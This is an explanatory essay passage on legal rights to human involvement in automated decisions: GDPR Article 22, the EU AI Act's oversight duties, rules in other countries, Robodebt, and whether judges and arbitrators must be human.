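Maria can also ask for an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, and the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit assessor had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending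 her a complex formula would not.

So the agency might tell Maria that she would have passed if she had not missed two payments last year. She can then check whether she missed them and contest the record if it is wrong. To meet the court's test, the explanation must describe what the system did, not just sound plausible. If the agency objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against Maria's right to know.

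The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. They are entitled to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review. The right applies even if the processing isn't the sole basis for the assessment, so Maria doesn't have to prove that the employee did nothing.

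Under any of these rules, the reviewer may refuse her the loan again, as long as the reviewer has considered what she said and could have decided otherwise.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its draft replaced the right "not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. The network of digital rights groups EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

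The change in wording might matter less than the groups fear, since the draft kept the same three exceptions. A second change would have made more difference to lenders. Under the Commission's draft, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Maria's lender could then rely on the contract exception even though it had employees who could read her file.

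The member states' governments, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change and accepted much of the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, but clarified in the preamble that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it.

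EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported on October 22, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they could not start negotiating with the European Parliament until Parliament had settled its own position. The proposal is not yet law, so Article 22 still has its 2016 wording.

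### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both AI systems as products and the decisions people make with them. Its strictest ordinary duties concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used for high-stakes decisions. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, hiring, access to public benefits, border control and the administration of justice. The duties fall partly on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and partly on the deployer, which uses it. In Maria's case, the credit agency might be the provider and the lender a deployer.

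Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is working badly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output; and
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A provider could satisfy Article 14 by supplying a system with a clear screen and a working override, and a lender using that system could still breach Article 26 by forbidding the employee who oversees it to use the override.

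Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act generally requires a person to approve each output. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, and argue that Article 14 instead requires a human on the loop, who is ready and able to intervene. A program that refused loans by default could therefore satisfy Article 14 if an employee was ready and able to stop it, but still break the GDPR if no exception applied. The AI Act does not displace the GDPR, so the lender has to comply with both.

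It will be hard to tell whether anyone is complying with Article 14 in substance. Bauer points out that a regulator can check whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot easily see whether the overseer can catch a mistake. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with an AI's help. A company can easily document that it told overseers about the bias. Testing them with planted errors would provide better evidence, but the act does not specifically require it.

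Article 6 exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they do not materially influence decisions. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines, open for consultation until June 2026, do not let providers obtain this exemption by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output.

#### Two people for a biometric match

The act does require approval for one kind of output, a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as a camera network that compares passing faces with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may treat this requirement as disproportionate, and so lift it, for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

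A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 4 percent. But both see the same two faces, and a strong resemblance may fool them both. In the worst case, the second reviewer repeats every mistake of the first, and the figure stays at 20 percent. Requiring two confirmations also loses more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of them and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 10 percent are lost.

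#### Explanations and prohibited uses

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system when a decision about them is based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also covers decisions that an employee actually made with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

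The act bans a few uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties begin on August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems that are products covered by certain EU safety laws, or safety components of such products. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU postponed the duties because of delays in writing technical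 standards and setting up national authorities.

Many systems may remain exempt for longer. If a system was on the market or in use before its start date, the act will apply to its operators only once its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, a company may keep selling units of the same type and model if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date and the design stays the same. Maria's lender could therefore buy an old scoring system in 2029 without taking on the duties in Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design never changes.

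This rule gives companies a reason to keep a system's old design when a better one would bring the system under the act. That incentive is weaker for systems that need frequent redesign to stay competitive, and the GDPR applies to old systems regardless.

The start date for Article 86 is less certain. The regulation postponed three sections of the act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so it formally began to apply on August 2, 2026. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the postponed sections include Article 6, which makes a listed system legally high-risk. A lender could argue that no listed system will be legally high-risk until December 2027. Maria could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring and that legislators who wanted to delay her right could have said so.

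The Omnibus also softened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Organizations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the Omnibus merely bought time. The delay creates a different problem for someone in Maria's position, who has to rely on the GDPR and credit law in the meantime. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the act to take full effect.

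### Rules outside the European Union

Other jurisdictions use the same three forms of the right but combine them differently.

| Place | Form of the right | Decisions covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mainly contest | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| Canada, federal government | Exclusion at the two upper impact levels | Administrative decisions by federal departments | In force, with revisions made in 2025 |
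| Quebec | Contest | Decisions based exclusively on automated processing | In force since September 2023 |
| China | Opt out | Automated decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | In force since November 2021 |
| California | Opt out, or contest if the business offers an appeal | Significant decisions by businesses without human involvement | Rules in force; existing uses must comply by January 1, 2027 |
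| Colorado | Contest | Consequential decisions that automated systems materially influence | New law takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has now largely reversed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may generally make solely automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless it uses especially sensitive data. It must tell people about a significant decision and let them comment on it, have a human intervene and contest the result. If Maria lived in Leeds, her lender could let the program refuse her, but someone would have to reconsider the refusal if she asked.

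The British act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, whereas European law leaves the definition to regulators and courts. The act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires decision-makers to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. This could give companies clearer rules, but it also lets a future government accept weak involvement without passing a new act.

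Canada's directive requires a human to make the decision at the two upper impact levels. This is the clearest exclusion of fully automated decisions in the table, but it binds only federal departments. A federal bill that would have regulated companies' automated decisions died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. In Quebec, a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person, explain the main factors if asked, and let the person put their case to an employee who is able to review the decision.

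China's Personal Information Protection Law goes further on paper than the British act. People significantly affected by an automated decision may demand an explanation and, as Shany notes, reject a decision made by a machine alone. The provision lists no exception for contracts. It also forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. But a right to refuse is useful only if the company must then offer a fair decision by a human, and the provision doesn't describe what that decision should involve.

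#### California and Colorado

In the United States, federal law gives people no general right to have a human make decisions about them. Federal credit law does require lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing an application, but the applicant cannot insist that a person reconsider it.

California's privacy regulator has one of the most exact definitions of human involvement. A person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who sees only the system's score doesn't meet this definition, and neither does one who reads the whole file but isn't allowed to overrule the score. If a business uses an automated system without such a person to make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, health care or lending, it must tell people beforehand and generally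 let them opt out.

A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably prefer appeals, because reviewers then handle only the results people object to. The rules also leave a large gap for borrowers, because California's privacy act exempts personal information already covered by a federal financial privacy law. This exemption applies to much of the information lenders hold about their customers.

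In 2024, Colorado passed a broader AI act that would have required an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law provides for human review of adverse decisions to the extent commercially reasonable. A company with many refusals and few employees could easily argue that review is not commercially reasonable, although errors may be most numerous in such cases.

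### Does a legal decision need a mental process?

A requirement for human thought can also work against the person affected by a decision. In 2014, an Australian named Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, received a computer-generated letter from the tax office saying he could settle his debt by paying a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said that nobody had decided to waive it. An official had entered information into a template that produced the letter, without checking the result.

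In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. No official had concluded that Pintarich should be excused the interest, so they found that the letter contained no decision and did not bind the tax office.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to change with technology, and that letting an agency disown a letter that looked exactly like a decision would undermine good administration. His view is more convincing as a matter of fairness, because the tax office chose to send letters by computer and Pintarich could not see what had happened in an official's mind.

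The majority's rule can also make an automated refusal harder to challenge. Australian courts review certain official decisions under a statute that applies only if there was a decision. If an automated refusal isn't a decision, the person may have nothing to challenge under that statute, although other legal routes remain. Several Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating what a computer does as an official's decision. Article 22 takes a better approach, because it allows a machine's output to count as a decision and gives people rights against it.

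### What Robodebt did at scale

Australia's experience also shows the risk of removing human checks. From 2015, its welfare agency used a program, later nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The program compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the program spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

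Suppose a student earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year and then lost her job. For the other half, she reported no income and correctly received benefits. The program would divide her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across 26 two-week periods, assigning A$1,000 of earnings to each, including those in which she had truthfully reported none.

Before Robodebt, officials examined discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the agency largely stopped doing this and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. It went from starting about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

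The underlying fault was legal, since an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular two weeks. Officials had sometimes calculated debts from averages by hand before the program existed, and those debts were just as unlawful. But requiring staff to investigate each case would have limited the damage, because they could not have made the mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and many would have found the payslips that disproved it.

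Appeals to humans did not stop the scheme either. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in individual cases that averaging did not establish a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, but it kept using the method on everyone else. It did not concede that a debt calculated this way was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case. A right to contest a decision helps the people who use it, but someone also has to make the agency apply the rulings to people who don't appeal.

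A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 and called for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. A modest change to privacy law, effective December 10, 2026, requires organizations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make using automated systems, but it does not require them to involve a human in those decisions.

### Who enforces the rules

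National data protection authorities enforce Article 22 and can fine an organization up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue. In 2022, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed more than 70 rulings by courts and regulators on automated decisions under the GDPR, some of which found no violation. That is a small number for four years across some thirty countries where lenders, employers and agencies make automated decisions every day.

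Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because its riders could not obtain human intervention or contest decisions by its algorithms. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it failed to properly explain why its software had refused credit cards to people with good credit. These cases suggest that a regulator can most easily prove that a company failed to provide an explanation or a way to object. Proving that an employee signed a refusal without thinking about it is harder, because the regulator needs evidence such as how long reviews took and how often employees overrode the machine.

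No authority can yet fine anyone for breaching Articles 14 or 26 of the AI Act, because neither applies until December 2027. National authorities will handle most cases, and financial supervisors will generally oversee banks. The European Commission's AI Office will supervise some systems built on general-purpose models, mainly where the same corporate group developed both the model and the system. Its powers extend to deployers within that group, but not to an unrelated lender that buys the system.

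Enforcement is narrower elsewhere. Only public officials can enforce California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's new law, so a person wrongly denied human review cannot sue under either. Britain's data protection regulator can issue large fines, but the new provisions have been in force for less than a year. Canada's federal departments face no fines for breaching the directive, which the government enforces through internal management. A person refused a benefit there can ask a court to review the decision, but must first suspect that something went wrong.

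## Must a judge be human?

Suppose Daniel broke into a house one night, took a laptop and ran when the owner came downstairs. He has pleaded guilty to burglary, and the law allows any sentence from probation to six years in prison. A program can estimate how likely he is to commit another crime, but sentences are also meant to deter crime and to give offenders what they deserve, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). A risk score can help a court identify dangerous people, but it doesn't measure what Daniel deserves.

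### What a sentence involves

Before choosing a sentence, the judge may have to settle disputed facts. Daniel says he thought the house was empty, but the prosecutor says Daniel saw a light upstairs. Similarly, in Eric Loomis's case, prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, while Loomis said he drove it only afterward. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, but the trial judge didn't believe his account and counted the shooting against him.

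Finding facts doesn't clearly require a human. A factual question, such as whether someone saw a light, has a right answer, so researchers could test a program on old cases in which conclusive evidence turned up later. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a test of this kind. Volokh admits that these cases differ from those in which the truth never comes out. But if a program did as well as people on the test, he sees no reason to trust it less than people in the uncertain cases.

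The judge also has to decide how much punishment Daniel deserves. A program with data on thousands of burglary sentences could calculate what offenders like him usually get, and it might treat them more evenly than two hundred judges with different temperaments. But the usual sentence may be too harsh, and whether it is depends partly on how serious burglary is compared with fraud, which is a question of values. Legislators could set the scale of punishments, as they could set a cutoff for detaining defendants, and let a program place Daniel on it.

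Punishment also expresses condemnation. In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that this distinguishes it from mere penalties such as parking tickets. A patient in quarantine may lose as much freedom as a prisoner, but nobody is condemning the patient. Feinberg thought prison expresses condemnation by convention, as black clothes express mourning. If he was right, a community could perhaps adopt the convention that a sentence imposed by a machine expresses the community's condemnation.

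Antony Duff's theory is harder to reconcile with a machine judge. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), Duff describes punishment as part of a two-way exchange. The court calls Daniel to answer to his fellow citizens, tells him he has done wrong, and tries to persuade him to repent and make amends. A program could write a fitting rebuke and respond sensibly to his apology, but it isn't one of the citizens he has to answer to. The theory of role-reversible judgment similarly holds that whoever judges Daniel should live under the same law.

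Real courts often fall short of Duff's ideal, for example when a judge approves a plea bargain in a few minutes. Duff's theory allows the judge to consult a program. But the length of a sentence is part of its message, since six years in prison condemns Daniel more severely than probation does. A judge who reads out a program's figure without considering whether Daniel deserves it is only delivering the message. If Duff is right, the judge has to agree with the sentence and be free to reject it.

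Finally, the judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. If the judge cites an earlier robbery as the reason for Daniel's three-year sentence, but his brother committed it, an appeal court can correct the mistake. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base a right to explanations of courts' AI systems on the value of being able to contest them. A machine could give reasons too, but if it added a year because of Daniel's address and convincingly attributed that year to the robbery, his lawyer would appeal on the wrong point.

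### Volokh's case for robot judges

Volokh thinks we should evaluate a judge's output, not the process that produces it. He imagines a contest in which a program and perhaps ten average judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. He doesn't require the program to be perfect, since human judges aren't perfect either. He says we should in principle accept it as a judge if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

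He compares this to a promotion. A law firm checks every brief a junior lawyer writes, then makes the lawyer a partner and stops checking. A court might begin by having a program draft opinions for a judge to review. If the judge almost never had to change them, the court could let the program decide cases. The program would be free of some human prejudices, such as favoring a lawyer who contributed to the judge's election campaign.

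Volokh answers the objection that machines lack compassion by arguing that we want compassionate judgments rather than compassionate judges, and that the panel can score opinions for compassion too. He accepts that a program's stated reasons might not be what produced its decision, but says the same is true of people. He concedes that American courts could not adopt AI judges without changes to the federal and state constitutions, and that hacking is a serious practical risk.

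Volokh's test has a weakness even if we care only about output. His program would write the best opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the most persuasive. But a very good advocate can persuade readers of either side. If the panel would have found the opposite opinion just as convincing, its agreement is weak evidence that the program decided correctly. The organizers could reduce this problem by showing the panel the best opinion for each side. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers and don't accept that persuasive output is enough to justify using them.

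The test also works less well for sentencing than for questions of law. An opinion might convince every expert that a contract is void, but hardly any argument could show that Daniel deserves 30 months rather than 36. The panel could reject absurd sentences and check whether the program treated similar offenders alike, but it would still have to choose between many defensible sentences.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to how an AI system would reach its decisions. He argues that even if the system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide a case, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh would reply that this doesn't matter if the system's opinions are sound. That reply works well when the parties mainly want a correct and affordable answer, as in many disputes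 about money. It is less convincing in Daniel's case if Duff is right, because a better opinion would not make the program one of Daniel's fellow citizens.

### How fair people find machine judges

Courts depend on people accepting their decisions, so it matters whether the public would see a robot judge as fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this in two experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,710 participants each read a story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how the decision was reached.

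On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap did not differ significantly between the camera case and the manslaughter case, although John had far more to lose in the second. In a larger experiment with 5,086 participants and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30. Neither increase differed clearly between human and machine judges.

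Participants rated a machine that held a hearing and decided in an understandable way about as fair as a human who did neither, but they rated a human who did both as fairer than the machine. A machine judge could therefore seem as fair as a human one in courts that decide without a hearing or clear reasons. Courts that already hold hearings and explain their decisions would seem less fair if they replaced their judges with machines.

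The researchers also estimated why participants thought the machine was less fair. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent, and doubts about whether it understood John's perspective for 12 percent. Whether John felt able to voice his arguments accounted for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If the estimates are right, much of the public's objection could fade as machines prove accurate. But people reading about John may care less about being heard than they would if they were facing prison themselves.

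More recent experiments tested having a human in the loop. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated AI judges' decisions less fair than human judges' decisions, but rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as human ones. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants considered sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation eliminated the gap in perceived fairness overall, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

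If people are satisfied with a judge who glances at a machine's recommendation and signs it, a court can gain their trust without making better decisions. Public opinion is then unlikely to force courts to review machine decisions properly. Perceived fairness is a reason to worry about replacing judges, but it is a poor guide to how judges should use a machine's advice.

### A language model hears an appeal

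Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with precedent strongly affecting its decisions. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

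The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error.

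Whether this makes the models better judges depends on what judges are for. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who think judges should apply statutes as written, ought to welcome a machine that does this better than people. Posner, who is more skeptical, points out that students also apply the law rigidly, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. He thinks models learn the "official story" in published opinions, but not the experience and institutional pressures that also shape decisions.

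The models' insensitivity to sympathetic facts seems like a strength in the war crimes appeal, because a defendant's likable character doesn't change the precedent. But in sentencing, the law often requires the judge to consider the offender's character and circumstances. A judge who learns that Daniel was stealing to pay for his daughter's medicine can go easier on him without ignoring the law. The experiments therefore don't show how well a model would sentence him. To find out, a court would have to test it on cases in which sympathetic facts were legally relevant.

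Posner doubts that AI will replace judges, partly because nobody can be sure that an AI's stated reasons are its real ones. For cases that could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He has a point, since the public can question a judge's values and, in some places, vote the judge out. But that may not be much comfort to a litigant who loses a case that could have gone the other way.

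### What *Loomis* allows

American courts had to decide how much a machine could influence a criminal sentence long before language models could write opinions. In State v. Loomis, the presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime by comparing him with groups of other people. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The trial judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret, the scores described groups rather than him, and the tool took his sex into account.

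The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores:

- A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- It may be one factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but not the determinative one.
- The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.
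- The presentence report must warn the judge about the tool's weaknesses, including its secret method, its reliance on group data and concerns that it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

Critics doubted that the warnings would have much effect. Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) called them warning labels and argued that the court had failed to protect Loomis's rights. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), objected that the warnings don't tell judges how strong the criticisms of the tool are. A judge who learns that "some studies" raise concerns about race still doesn't know whether to ignore the score or adjust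 it slightly.

Loomis's case supports the critics. His presentence report already said that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them when refusing probation.

The line between permitted and forbidden uses is also hard to draw. A judge may consider the score when asking whether Loomis could live safely in the community, but may not use it to determine whether he goes to prison. If the judge decides he couldn't, though, prison usually follows. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, said that, other things being equal, a high score will make an offender much less likely to avoid prison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*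 to say that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely on" it, but it isn't clear how anyone could tell from a transcript which a judge had done.

The trial judge later said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score. If so, the score neither harmed Loomis nor helped the court. But the judge may not have known, since people find it hard to say what they would have decided without information they have already read. A stronger safeguard would be to require judges to record a provisional sentence before they see the score and then explain any change. An appeal court could then see what difference the score made. That difference may be small, since experiments on bail suggest that judges often disregard risk scores.

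### Rules for judges

The EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024) says that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a binding prohibition by itself. The Act doesn't ban systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, but it classes them as high-risk. The binding limits on machine judges come mainly from other law, including national constitutions and the EU's rules on automated decisions. In criminal matters, a separate EU directive generally forbids solely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law authorizes them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

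Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk. But under European Commission guidance, a product that combines a harmless preparatory step with modules that draft text for the final decision must be assessed as a whole. A court could not avoid the rules for high-risk systems by describing a program that writes its judgments as a filing system.

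China's Supreme People's Court took a firmer position in a 2022 opinion, which said that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, judges remain responsible for their decisions, and both judges and litigants may choose not to use AI. But the same opinion encouraged courts to use software that warns when a judgment deviates from similar cases. A judge who expects a warning, and perhaps a supervisor's questions, may feel pressure to rule as other judges have, even though the decision is formally the judge's own. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia, and argues that they interpret shared principles such as transparency and fairness very differently.

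In 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, used ChatGPT in a case about whether an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging fees, and included some of its answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the program. It held that judges may not let AI replace their own reasoning about the facts, the evidence and the law, and that they should disclose and check their use of it. Whether the judge decided first is a sensible test, but it is hard to enforce because usually only the judge knows.

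The October 2025 version of the guidance for judges in England and Wales permits AI for tasks such as summarizing documents but advises against using it for legal research and analysis. It also reminds judges that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name. July 2025 interim guidance for US federal courts cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and tells users to verify AI's work. Individual courts set many of their own rules.

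Over 60 percent of judges in a survey had used AI in their work, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *My law clerks would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour* (Althouse, 2026). A federal judge in Texas told the Post that AI produces a chronology of events instantly, and called it "an extra set of eyes". In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) think judges have only unsatisfactory options for using AI, and propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the best models.

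A chronology prepared by a tool can decide a case if it leaves out the one phone call that gives the defendant an alibi. Judges therefore still need to read the important documents themselves, which reduces the time the tool saves.

### When a judge relies on AI anyway

In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a robbery conviction because nobody could tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's. The judge, in the province of Chubut, had sentenced the defendant to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment included a line, evidently left over from a chatbot's reply, about the revised section being ready to copy and paste. The defendant was entitled to a reasoned decision by the judge assigned to his case, so the appeal court could order a new trial before a different judge without finding the man innocent.

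Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers noticed serious errors, such as quotations that did not exist. Both later told the Senate that their staff had used AI to help draft the orders. These mistakes were easy to find because anyone could look up the quotations. It would be much harder to discover that a judge had adopted a competent draft without thinking about it. As models make fewer obvious errors, courts will have less evidence of this kind and will have to rely more on disclosure and on records of how judges use the tools.

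### Arbitration by consent

Volokh expected machines to decide private arbitrations before they decided court cases. Two companies that disagree about a late delivery may care more about a quick, cheap answer than about who gives it. They can also test a program on sample cases before agreeing to use it. If a trade association and a consumer group both approved the results, their members would have some reason to trust the program.

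Consent weakens most of the arguments for a human judge. A court can bind people who never agreed to appear before it, while an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. Someone who has a right to be judged by a person may give it up, as people give up the right to a trial when they settle. An arbitrator in a contract dispute also doesn't condemn anyone on the community's behalf. The parties still need a fair procedure, but they can decide for themselves whether a human arbitrator is worth the cost.

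So far, parties who agree to arbitration by AI are usually agreeing to a human who works with a machine. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on paper. The system analyzes the claims and drafts a decision, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award. Bridget McCormack, who runs the association, is a former chief justice of Michigan. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) notes that her work there included reviewing complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence.

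Reports of a fully automated small-claims court in Estonia are less reliable. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Estonia was piloting AI decisions in some small claims, and The Nation (2026) reported that the country was using AI judges for them. But Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge and had never planned to.

Agreeing to arbitration is also not the same as agreeing to let a machine decide. In 2025, the consumer John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favor of the video game company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write the decision. He argued that he had agreed to a human arbitrator. This objection is sound in principle, even if the award was correct, because the arbitrator's power over him comes from the agreement. Some countries don't leave the choice to the parties; French law, for example,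 allows only a natural person to serve as arbitrator in domestic cases.

Consent is also less meaningful when one side writes the terms. A bank could require machine arbitration in every credit card contract, and customers who need a card may find the same clause at every other bank. They would have a real choice only if they could ask for a human arbitrator after a dispute arose, at a cost they could afford.

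This problem is worst in criminal cases. Suppose prosecutors offered Daniel a year off his sentence if he let a program set it. He might accept out of fear of the judge, just as some innocent defendants plead guilty out of fear of a trial. Even if he chose freely, he would waive only his own claim to a human judge. If a sentence condemns him on behalf of his fellow citizens, they also have an interest in who passes it, and he can't waive that interest for them.

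## Which medical decisions must a clinician make?

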